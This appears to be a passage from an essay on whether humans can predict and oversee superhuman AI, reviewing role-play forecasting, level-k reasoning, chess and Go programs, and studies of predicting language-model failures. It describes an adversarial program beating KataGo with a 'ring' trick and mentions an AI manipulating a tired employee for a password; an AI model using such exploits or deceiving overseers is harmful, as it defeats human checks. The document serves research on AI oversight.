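Conflicts are a closer match to red-teaming, since the other side has its own aims and reacts to what one does. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the same advice, to predict someone's decision by imagining oneself in their place, on nine real conflicts. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour, whom they counted as novices. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Neither group clearly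 did better than guessing, because luck alone typically shifts the result by about four percentage points in a sample of about a hundred forecasts.

Then they had groups of novices act out the conflicts. Each group played one side and dealt with the others, and their decisions counted as the forecast. This method, called simulated interaction, was right 60% of the time.

Expertise does not seem to improve forecasts the way acting out the roles does. An earlier paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice ones on eight conflicts and found both little better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. Armstrong also asked 21 game theorists to forecast five conflicts, as he recounts in Knowledge at Wharton. They were right 28% of the time, against 27% for students working unaided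 and 61% for students who acted out the roles.

Armstrong's 2001 review reports the results of five cases separately. The people giving opinions in these studies were also mostly students, and Armstrong disguised the past cases so that nobody would recognise them.

| Conflict | Guessing | Opinion | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company told to withdraw a harmful drug | 20% | 34% | 76% |
| Appliance maker offers a supermarket chain a discount scheme | 33% | 3% | 75% |
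| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 3% | 29% |
| Journal editors negotiate royalties with their publisher | 25% | 12% | 42% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 33% | 27% | 60% |

In four of the five cases, opinion did worse than guessing. Only 3% of those asked expected the supermarket chain to accept the scheme, which it did. Armstrong points out that researchers tend to choose past cases with surprising outcomes, which makes opinion look worse than it is. The football case doesn't have this problem, because he ran the role-play and published his prediction of a strike before the strike happened. Most of this evidence comes from Armstrong, Green and their collaborators, who favour role-play. Several of the cases also rest on a few dozen forecasts or fewer.

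The drug case also shows that people can be wrong about themselves. When Armstrong asked individuals what they would do about the drug, 2% said they would keep marketing it and fight the regulator. When he had groups act as the company's board of directors, 76% of the boards chose to do that, as the real company had. Role thinking requires people to predict how they would act in a position they have never held, and they may not know. Telling them about the position didn't help much either. In two of the cases, Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the problem from the decision makers' point of view before predicting. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who knew nothing about the roles.

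Testers could act out a conflict with an AI system, with one of them playing the AI. Armstrong advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent, although the little evidence he found suggests that casting isn't critical, and novices often gave results like those of experts. But a student and a company director differ mainly in what they know and want. A student playing the director doesn't need a theory of how people behave under pressure, because the student will react to it as a person does. A student playing an AI will also react as a person does, which may not be how the AI would react. The player can contribute only moves that a human would think of and, by the imitation argument, cannot play the part better than they could play the game for themselves. The testers would therefore be rehearsing against a clever human and might become overconfident.

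The testers might still learn something about how the people in the conflict would behave. For example, if an AI system needs a password from a tired employee, role-play should be fairly good at predicting whether the employee would hand it over. Players may also discover outcomes that nobody had listed, which Armstrong mentions as an advantage of the method. The testers could have another AI system play the AI's part, but the forecast would then depend on how similar the two systems are.

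### Opponents who think further ahead

With role-play, people don't have to decide how far ahead an opponent is thinking, as they do when they reason about the opponent on their own. Economists study this decision with a game in which every player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

A player who doesn't think about the others might name any number, so a crowd of such players would average about 50. Economists call them level 0. A level-1 player expects that crowd and names two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects a crowd of level-1 players and names two-thirds of 33, or 22. In general:

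choice at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

Level 3 gives 15, level 4 gives 10, and level 10 gives less than 1. If everyone reasoned without limit and expected the others to do the same, they would all name 0. Most people playing for the first time seem to take only one or two steps of reasoning.

In this model, called level-k reasoning, each player assumes that the others think fewer steps ahead than she does. A level-2 player expects the others to name 33, so she names 22. She can't anticipate a level-3 player, who names 15, because that player is responding to level-2 players, and she assumes nobody else reasons as she does. If she changed her mind and allowed for level-3 players, her best answer would be 10. That would make her a level-4 player, who still assumes that nobody else reaches level 4 or higher.

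If the level-2 player sees someone name 15, she will probably mistake it for a careless guess by a level-0 player. A chess spectator who dismisses Deep Blue's strange move as a blunder makes the same mistake.

The game is a poor model of a qualitatively better mind, because each level only repeats the calculation of the one before. A slow player with a pencil can reach level 10 in a couple of minutes. A level-2 player stops at level 2 because of what she assumes about the other players, and she can drop that assumption if someone tells her they are mathematicians. Reasoning further doesn't guarantee a win. If the average is 30, the best choice is 20, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 does badly. To win, a player needs an accurate idea of how the others think. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing may have a more accurate model of how people think than its testers have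 of how the system does.

### Recognising better work

People who can't predict a good plan may also have trouble recognising one. In the third study of *Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), students took a grammar test, and some weeks later those who had scored in the top and bottom quarters marked the tests of five of their peers. The bottom quarter marked less accurately. Kruger and Dunning argue that writing a correct sentence takes much the same knowledge as recognising one, so a person without that knowledge fails at both.

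The paper is better known for its claim that weak performers greatly overrate themselves, and critics have since attacked the statistics behind it. An article in Fortune (2023) explains that comparing ranks exaggerates how badly the weakest students judged themselves. Nearly all the students thought they were a bit above average. The lowest-scoring students believed they had beaten 62% of the other test-takers, and the highest-scoring students believed they had beaten 68%. Because students in the bottom quarter beat only 12.5% of the others on average, their belief that they were a bit above average counts as an error of 49.5 percentage points.

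The same pattern would appear if the students had no insight at all and guessed their rank at random. Every group's average guess would be about 50, so the bottom quarter would seem to overrate themselves by 37.5 points and the top quarter to underrate themselves by as much. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes a related objection, that the researchers in effect compare the score with itself, because they compare it with the student's error, which is the student's estimate minus that score.

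This criticism does not apply to the marking exercise, because the researchers compared the marks students gave other people with those people's scores, and random marking would not have made the weak students look worse at marking than the strong ones. This finding is narrower than the famous one but more relevant to oversight of AI. It is also only about grammar. Some work, such as finding the prime factors of a number, is much easier to check than to do, and a weak performer could mark a strong performer's work accurately in those cases.

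Answers about chess positions are harder to check. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) gave 102 tournament players in Lebanon eight minutes to judge ten positions. For each position, the players chose one of four answers about which side was ahead and by how much. Chess programs determined the correct answers. The players then saw an adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to change their own. One adviser was an International Master whose rating of 2,335 was higher than any of the players'. He got about 75% of the positions right. The other adviser, a casual player, got about 15% right, which is worse than guessing.

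The master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points, from 41.2% to 50.8% among the stronger half of the players and from 32.9% to 42.5% among the weaker half. Bouacida and colleagues calculated that if the players had followed advice whenever they could expect it to help, the stronger half would have gained another 22 points and the weaker half another 30. Both groups would then have reached about 73%, close to the master's own score.

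Some players knew which adviser was the master. When they disagreed with him, they kept their own answer about half the time. Others knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. They kept their own answers more often, 64% of the time in the weaker half and 80% in the stronger half, and the researchers found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. An earlier version of the paper, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), estimates that these players would have scored 43 points higher in the weaker half and 38 in the stronger half if they had recognised every correct answer the master showed them.

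The experiment mixes two different failings. Players can ignore someone they know is a master, because they are stubborn or enjoy deciding for themselves, and they can fail to tell a master's answers from a beginner's. The second failing is more worrying for anyone who has to approve an AI system's plans, but the experiment made it hard to recognise better answers. Players saw only a number, without reasons, and had less than half a minute for each position. A reviewer of AI-written code usually gets an explanation and can run the code, though a good explanation could also persuade people to accept a bad move.

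The advisers were also human. Bouacida and colleagues note that chess players have treated computer analysis as the most reliable standard since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so the same players might well have deferred to a program. People who defer to a system because of its reputation get better chess answers without recognising good advice themselves, and they have no protection if the system is wrong or dishonest.

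### Misjudging people who know less

If people judge others by themselves, less skilled people should underestimate experts, and experts should overestimate beginners. The second error is well documented. In 1999, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and deleting a voicemail message. According to the training company OpenSesame, experts greatly underestimated the time beginners needed, and the error grew with the predictor's expertise.

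Psychologists call this the curse of expertise, or the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2023) cite studies in which teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimated what their students knew. Warning people about the bias does not seem to reduce it. Kruger and Dunning thought a similar bias led their best students to place themselves too low. According to *Is the Dunning-Kruger Effect real* (Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), they attributed the error to false consensus, the belief that other people are more like oneself than they are. A student who finds a test easy assumes that everyone did. The statistical objection applies to this result as much as to the finding that the weakest students placed themselves too high, so Hinds's experiment is better evidence.

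AI abilities are so jagged that an evaluator is better than the model at some tasks and worse at others. Self-anchoring would therefore lead evaluators to overestimate the model on the tasks they do better and underestimate it on the rest. A general tendency to underrate machines would produce only underestimates, and a general enthusiasm for them only overestimates. Hinds's result also makes it unsafe to rely on experts alone, since a skilled programmer may be less likely than others to notice that a model can't do something she finds trivial.

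### Minds that are not human

How far these findings apply to AI depends partly on whether people still start from their own perspective when they know the other mind is very different. Epley and colleagues (2004) suggested that people may do this less when predicting members of radically different groups, because their own perspective seems irrelevant or because they already have a stereotype to use. People have many stereotypes about AI, many of them from films, and an evaluator who pictures AI as a coldly logical robot is making a different mistake from one who pictures it as a fast colleague.

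Research on religious belief suggests the opposite. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009) studied how people reason about a mind they believe to be far greater than any human's. People's own opinions on social and ethical questions matched what they thought God believed more closely than what they thought other people believed. Changing people's opinions also changed their estimates of God's opinions, so the match was not simply because believers take their opinions from their religion. Believing that a mind is superior therefore does not stop people from attributing their own views to it, and may encourage them to. However, the study covered only opinions, and the estimates could not be checked for accuracy, so it provides little evidence about how well people would predict a superior mind's plans or abilities.

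Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found in *Making sense by making sentient* that people see more human qualities in things whose behaviour they can't predict. If that also holds for AI systems, people would rely most on the comparison with humans when a system is hard to predict, which is when the comparison fits worst.

The habit of starting from oneself is much more likely to carry over to predicting AI systems than the accuracy figures are. It often works among people, which is presumably why they have it. Spouses share many preferences, and students negotiate much like company directors. People can't assume that an AI system is similar to them, even if it learned from human writing and sounds like a person. It may phrase an apology much as people do but find a flaw in a program in a very different way. The 60% accuracy that role-players achieved therefore doesn't show how well people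 could role-play an AI, and chess players who had trouble recognising good advice from a human master might have even more trouble with advice from a less humanlike player.

Eyal and colleagues recommend getting information from the other mind instead of imagining it, and this remedy has a better chance of carrying over to AI systems. Asking an AI system about itself is less dependable than asking a husband which films he likes, because the system's account of its own workings may be wrong or dishonest. But evaluators can also run the system on the same problem a thousand times and count how often it responds in each way, which they could not do with a person.

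## Chess and Go: people facing programs that play better than anyone

For years, chess and Go players have been able to consult programs that beat every human. Several of the best are free, and anyone can use one to see what move it would play in any position, as often as they like. Researchers can also check players' judgments about these programs move by move, which they can rarely do for judgments about other AI systems.

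### Learning without human teachers

The programmers of early chess machines built human chess knowledge into them. AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Both are worthless at first, and the program improves them by repeating a cycle:

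1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly.
2. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, because it has looked at the consequences.
3. Training adjusts the network, bringing its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.
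4. The improved network guides the search in the next game.

Human beginners learn from a teacher that a queen is worth nine points and a knight three, and they may follow such rules for life without testing them. AlphaZero learns without human examples and keeps a habit only if it helps the program win. AlphaGo Zero, which also learned without human examples, won 89 games and lost 11 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the world's top player, Ke Jie, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

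Strong players found some of AlphaZero's chess strange. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, mention that it advanced the pawns on the edges of the board, which beginners usually learn to leave alone early in the game. It also made long-term sacrifices. Human players readily give up pieces when they can see what they will get in return a few moves later, but AlphaZero gave them up for more space or a badly placed enemy piece, advantages that might not matter for another thirty moves.

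One of AlphaZero's 2017 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, has both features. Commentators call it the Immortal Zugzwang, after the chess term for a position in which any move makes things worse. AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the opening, later advanced its h-pawn up the edge of the board, and gave up a rook for a knight. Stockfish's queen ended up shut in the corner, and its other pieces could hardly move without losing something.

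AlphaZero never saw a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the network had learned to represent. Presumably people and the program arrived at the same concepts because the rules of chess reward them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. Either the deeper layers rely less on human concepts, or they store them in a form that the researchers' test could not detect.

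### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned from thousands of expert games before it played against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

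Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, he thought AlphaGo's October games showed it was a few levels below him, and that it had not had enough time to improve. Almost none of the strongest players thought AlphaGo would win, according to *Part 4* (2016), a blog post about predictions of the match. They pointed to AlphaGo's apparent mistakes, and to errors by Fan Hui that Lee was unlikely to make. On a Go forum, seven people correctly predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, recalled expecting Lee to win but being very uncertain, because nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved since October. Google admitted that the result surprised its own team too.

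These were predictions of success, which are supposed to be easy. But under Vingean uncertainty, people can be confident about the result only if they know who is stronger, and the professionals had to work that out from five games. They judged AlphaGo as they would a human opponent, and seem to have assumed it would improve at human speed. Five months is a short time for a professional to improve, but a program can play more games against itself in that time than a person plays in a lifetime. An odd move by a human is often a mistake, but AlphaGo sometimes gave away points it did not need because it was built to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin.

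The most famous move of the match, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, surprised the commentators. Based on its training on human games, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. It played the move anyway because it estimated that it gave a good chance of winning.

With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were free, so someone who knew nothing about Go and guessed at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of picking the program's move. A predictor who relied on accurate knowledge of human play would have given that move a probability about thirty times smaller. Expertise helps in most positions, but it can make a prediction worse than random guessing when the program departs this far from human habits.

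People occasionally find moves that a good model of human play practically rules out, so an improbable move is not always a superhuman one. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which helped him win and also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. Kasparov had a similar shock in 1997, when Deep Blue gradually built up an advantage and then denied him any counterplay. He accused IBM of cheating and kept up the charge for nearly twenty years. Both champions seem to have pictured a calculator rather than a fast human, so they expected too little of the program and were surprised when it played in a way they associated with people.

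### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether the best human players could learn ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. The journal version of their work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes a way to find such ideas without anyone naming them first.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces the line of play it prefers and other lines that it rejects. At each step, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a simple pattern, v, that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of a rejected one:

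minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activity t steps into the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. The resulting pattern is a candidate concept. It might represent something like how active White's pieces are, or something that has no name. If AlphaZero is avoiding the concept, as when it prevents an opponent's plan, the inequality is reversed.

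The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by choosing positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested the candidate concepts in two ways.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took a copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

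To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and reduced each set to its main patterns. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests. A concept can pass the novelty test without being new to people, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but have had no occasion to play it.

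One puzzle illustrates the surviving ideas. A grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

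Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

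Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

The sample was very small, at four people, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, so the standard error calculated across concepts in the usual way would be at least about 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

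The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. No grandmaster skipped AlphaZero's solutions, or studied unrelated positions instead, before solving the second set of puzzles. They may have improved because they had warmed up or because the second set happened to be easier, which is quite possible with only four puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the solutions may have primed them to look for odd moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept.

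Priming would not undermine the result if the goal is only prediction. If a world champion can anticipate AlphaZero's moves more often just by expecting it to break human rules, that is a simple and useful lesson. But the training would then improve his predictions without improving his understanding, and he might mistake a weaker program's blunders for deep ideas.

### What Go players learned

Go provides much more data on how people learn from superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after KataGo's choice. They scored each human move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's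 choice gave a 55% chance and the human move 52%, the human move scored 97.

The average quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games earlier in the game. In Shin and colleagues' data, a move that broke with precedent scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves before the programs arrived, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was less than 0.1 points.

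Players seem to have learned something general from the programs, though memorising the programs' moves probably explains part of their improvement. To test for memorisation, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.

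A rise in players' performance after 2016 does not by itself prove that the programs caused it, but a natural experiment in Go supports that explanation. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), an analysis of millions of moves by elite chess players, cites earlier research on Go players serving in the Korean army. They had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that seeing a program's reasoning seemed to improve human decisions, which suggests that players need more than its final choice.

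People can therefore absorb ideas that no human had produced in centuries of play. This supports Deutsch's claim that human minds are not closed to such ideas and weakens the case for strong cognitive uncontainability in board games. But the players learned these ideas after the programs had demonstrated them, and they still play worse than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a Go rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are on a comparable scale, the best human could expect to win fewer than one in a thousand games against it.

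### Who can predict whom

Programs can predict human players quite well. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a chess program called Maia on millions of online games between people to predict the move a person would play, whether or not it was the best one. Different versions specialised in players of different ratings. Maia was right about half the time. The move rated best by Stockfish, a far stronger program, matched the human move only about two times in five at best. Being much better at a game therefore does not make a program good at predicting the people who play it, and Maia predicts them better because it was trained on their games.

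Computers can also predict when people will go wrong. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used chess positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn one into a loss. For each position, they calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders.

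In a set of amateur moves, half of them blunders, the share of available moves that would be blunders was enough to predict with 73% accuracy whether a player would blunder. Adding more detail about the position's difficulty raised the accuracy to 75%. The two players' ratings gave only 55%, and the player's remaining time 53%. Elite players rated 2,700 blundered more often when 90% of their available moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1,200 did when 30% were. Anderson and colleagues also found a few common positions where better players blundered more often than weaker ones.

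In an online quiz, 720 participants from chess forums then tried a similar task. They looked at pairs of positions and judged in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the computer model. The participants could use everything they knew about chess, and they were judging other humans, but a model that relied mainly on counting bad moves still did better. Evaluators might similarly ask how many ways there are to fail at a task before asking how capable the system is, though they wouldn't have a solved game to help them count.

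Nobody appears to have published the reverse experiment, in which people predict a superhuman program's next move and researchers count how often they are right. Two of the results already described give a rough idea. Shin and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of Go games and found that about 40% of professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, so professionals who predicted that it would play whatever they would play themselves would be right about that often in this part of the game. The grandmasters scored 25% before studying AlphaZero's solutions, but their test was harder, because the researchers had chosen positions where its ideas were likely to be unfamiliar. In both cases people were looking for the best move, and they might have done better if asked to predict the program's move. People's average accuracy may therefore not be very far behind Maia's, although their misses probably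 include many of the moves that decide games.

Skill also affects how well people judge positions that others have reached, much as a supervisor must judge a plan that an AI system proposes. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed 63 strong players 56 positions for five seconds each. The players rated each position on a seven-step scale, from decisive advantage for Black to decisive advantage for White. The researchers then compared these ratings with a chess program's. Differences in Elo rating accounted for 44% of the variance in the players' errors. Candidate masters were wrong by 1.58 steps on average, and world-class players by 1.17.

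Those errors are large. The study used equal numbers of positions at each of the seven steps, so a person who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by 1.71 steps on average. The candidate masters did barely better. Chassy and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and calculated that a player would need a rating of 4,366 to make no errors, about 1,500 points above the world's best player, though the trend is unlikely to stay straight that far. The players would surely have done better with more time, but the result suggests that a quick look is a poor safeguard. It may also help explain why the tournament players in the Lebanese advice experiment, who had less than half a minute for each position, struggled to recognise good advice.

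### Weaknesses that no strong player has

Superhuman programs can also lose through mistakes that would embarrass an amateur. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well.

Its main method is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses enough stones to lose the game. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He said a human opponent would easily have noticed the danger.

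Pelrine's wins against KataGo are an exception to the rule that people can predict success from ratings. An observer who relied on the Elo formula would have been almost certain that Pelrine would lose. But a rating summarises results against past opponents, and hardly any of KataGo's had played the way Pelrine did.

An observer who thought of KataGo as a sped-up human would have been misled in the same direction. KataGo can misjudge whether a large group is in danger, a mistake we wouldn't expect from a person who had played that well for years. Players had used superhuman programs daily since 2017, but this weakness became widely known only after another program exposed it by playing against KataGo repeatedly. Once people had seen the method, they could understand it and use it themselves.

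The weakness has proved difficult to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training programs on hand-made examples of the attack, training them through repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing the type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. KataGo's developers knew exactly what the problem looked like and could generate as many examples of it as they wanted, advantages that evaluators of general AI systems seldom have.

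### What the board makes easier

Chess and Go are unusually favorable settings for prediction because predictors know the rules, the players' goal and usually their ratings. Anyone can also replay a position exactly and see the program's evaluation of it. An evaluator testing an AI agent with internet access may have none of these advantages.

In one respect, prediction can be easier outside games, because many real tasks leave time to notice a mistake and correct it, whereas missing a single move can decide a game of Go between strong players. Unlike Lee Sedol at the board, people can also consult colleagues, ask a system to explain a proposal before they accept it, and refuse to let the system carry it out.

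## Experiments on predicting where language models succeed and fail

A chess rating is useful because a player who handles one position well will probably handle the next one well. Language models can attempt questions on almost any subject, but they have no single level of skill. Someone who has seen a model do well at one task still has to guess how it will do at another, and a few experiments have measured how people make that guess.

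### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people form expectations about other questions from an answer they have seen.

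The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test sets. The tasks covered law, literature, mathematics, and puzzles that researchers had picked because language models did poorly on them. The survey, which did not name the model, produced 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This seems at odds with *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, whose participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated. But a single answer is weak evidence, so a sensible person might ignore it. To get more informative examples, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages, using earlier results to choose pairs that were more likely to change people's minds.

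They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether people would change their estimate. Given one pair of questions where people had changed their estimate and one where they hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A simpler method based only on whether the model's first answer was right scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. So people's inferences follow a pattern that a program can learn.

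Part of the pattern is that people give failures more weight than successes. BERT's average predicted chance that a person would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, seeing a model answer an easy question about colour correctly hardly changes people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but seeing it answer wrongly does change them. Teachers judge students in much the same way, since a student who doesn't know their colours is unlikely to know chemistry, while one who does may still know none. But the survey covered only language models. A second group judging a person's answers would have shown whether people use the same rule for both.

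### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If each kind makes up a third of the questions, the second model, though more capable, gets a third of them wrong.

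To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them, using BERT's predictions in place of live users. They scored each model as follows:

score = average of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the probability of success that people are predicted to give it. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. An α of 1 corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least 50% sure it will answer correctly, and an α of 99 to a user who needs to be 99% sure.

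| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 90% | Score at 95% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

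The direction of the effect may be real, but the effect is very small. With α at 99, the score is close to the average doubt, 1 − b, on the questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people would give it roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. People probably expect slightly more of GPT-4 because its first answer is more often right, which raises their expectations on all questions, including those it gets wrong. Because the formula divides by the total weight, the score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. People may be slightly less wary of GPT-4 when it is wrong and still end up with fewer errors by using it.

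The individual failures are more informative than the scores. After Llama-2 solved a problem about consumer spending, survey respondents became more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. It also tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical problem. In people, the abilities in each pair nearly always go together.

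### Whether models fail where people do

People could allow for a model's uneven abilities if they knew roughly where it would fail. The obvious guess is that it fails on tasks people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, the strongest being GPT-4. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions, and reorganised information such as a conference schedule.

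For each task, the researchers looked for a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They converted it into the percentage of people expected to fail, which was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 50% for unscrambling "ngiotuq".

Models did worse on questions that were harder for people, and the correlations were high for every model family and task except addition in one family. People can therefore use their own sense of difficulty to help predict whether a model will succeed. This supports the comparison with humans less than it seems to, because longer sums give any system more places to go wrong, as chess positions with many bad moves do, so people and models can struggle with the same sums for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues also found these correlations within tasks. Someone who knows that a model will do better on short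 anagrams than on long ones still can't tell whether a model that is good at anagrams knows geography.

The guide was least reliable on easy questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions, and science was the only area where it had a range of easy questions with almost no errors. Zhou and colleagues describe the confusion of a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers and then fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". The same model may succeed if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead.

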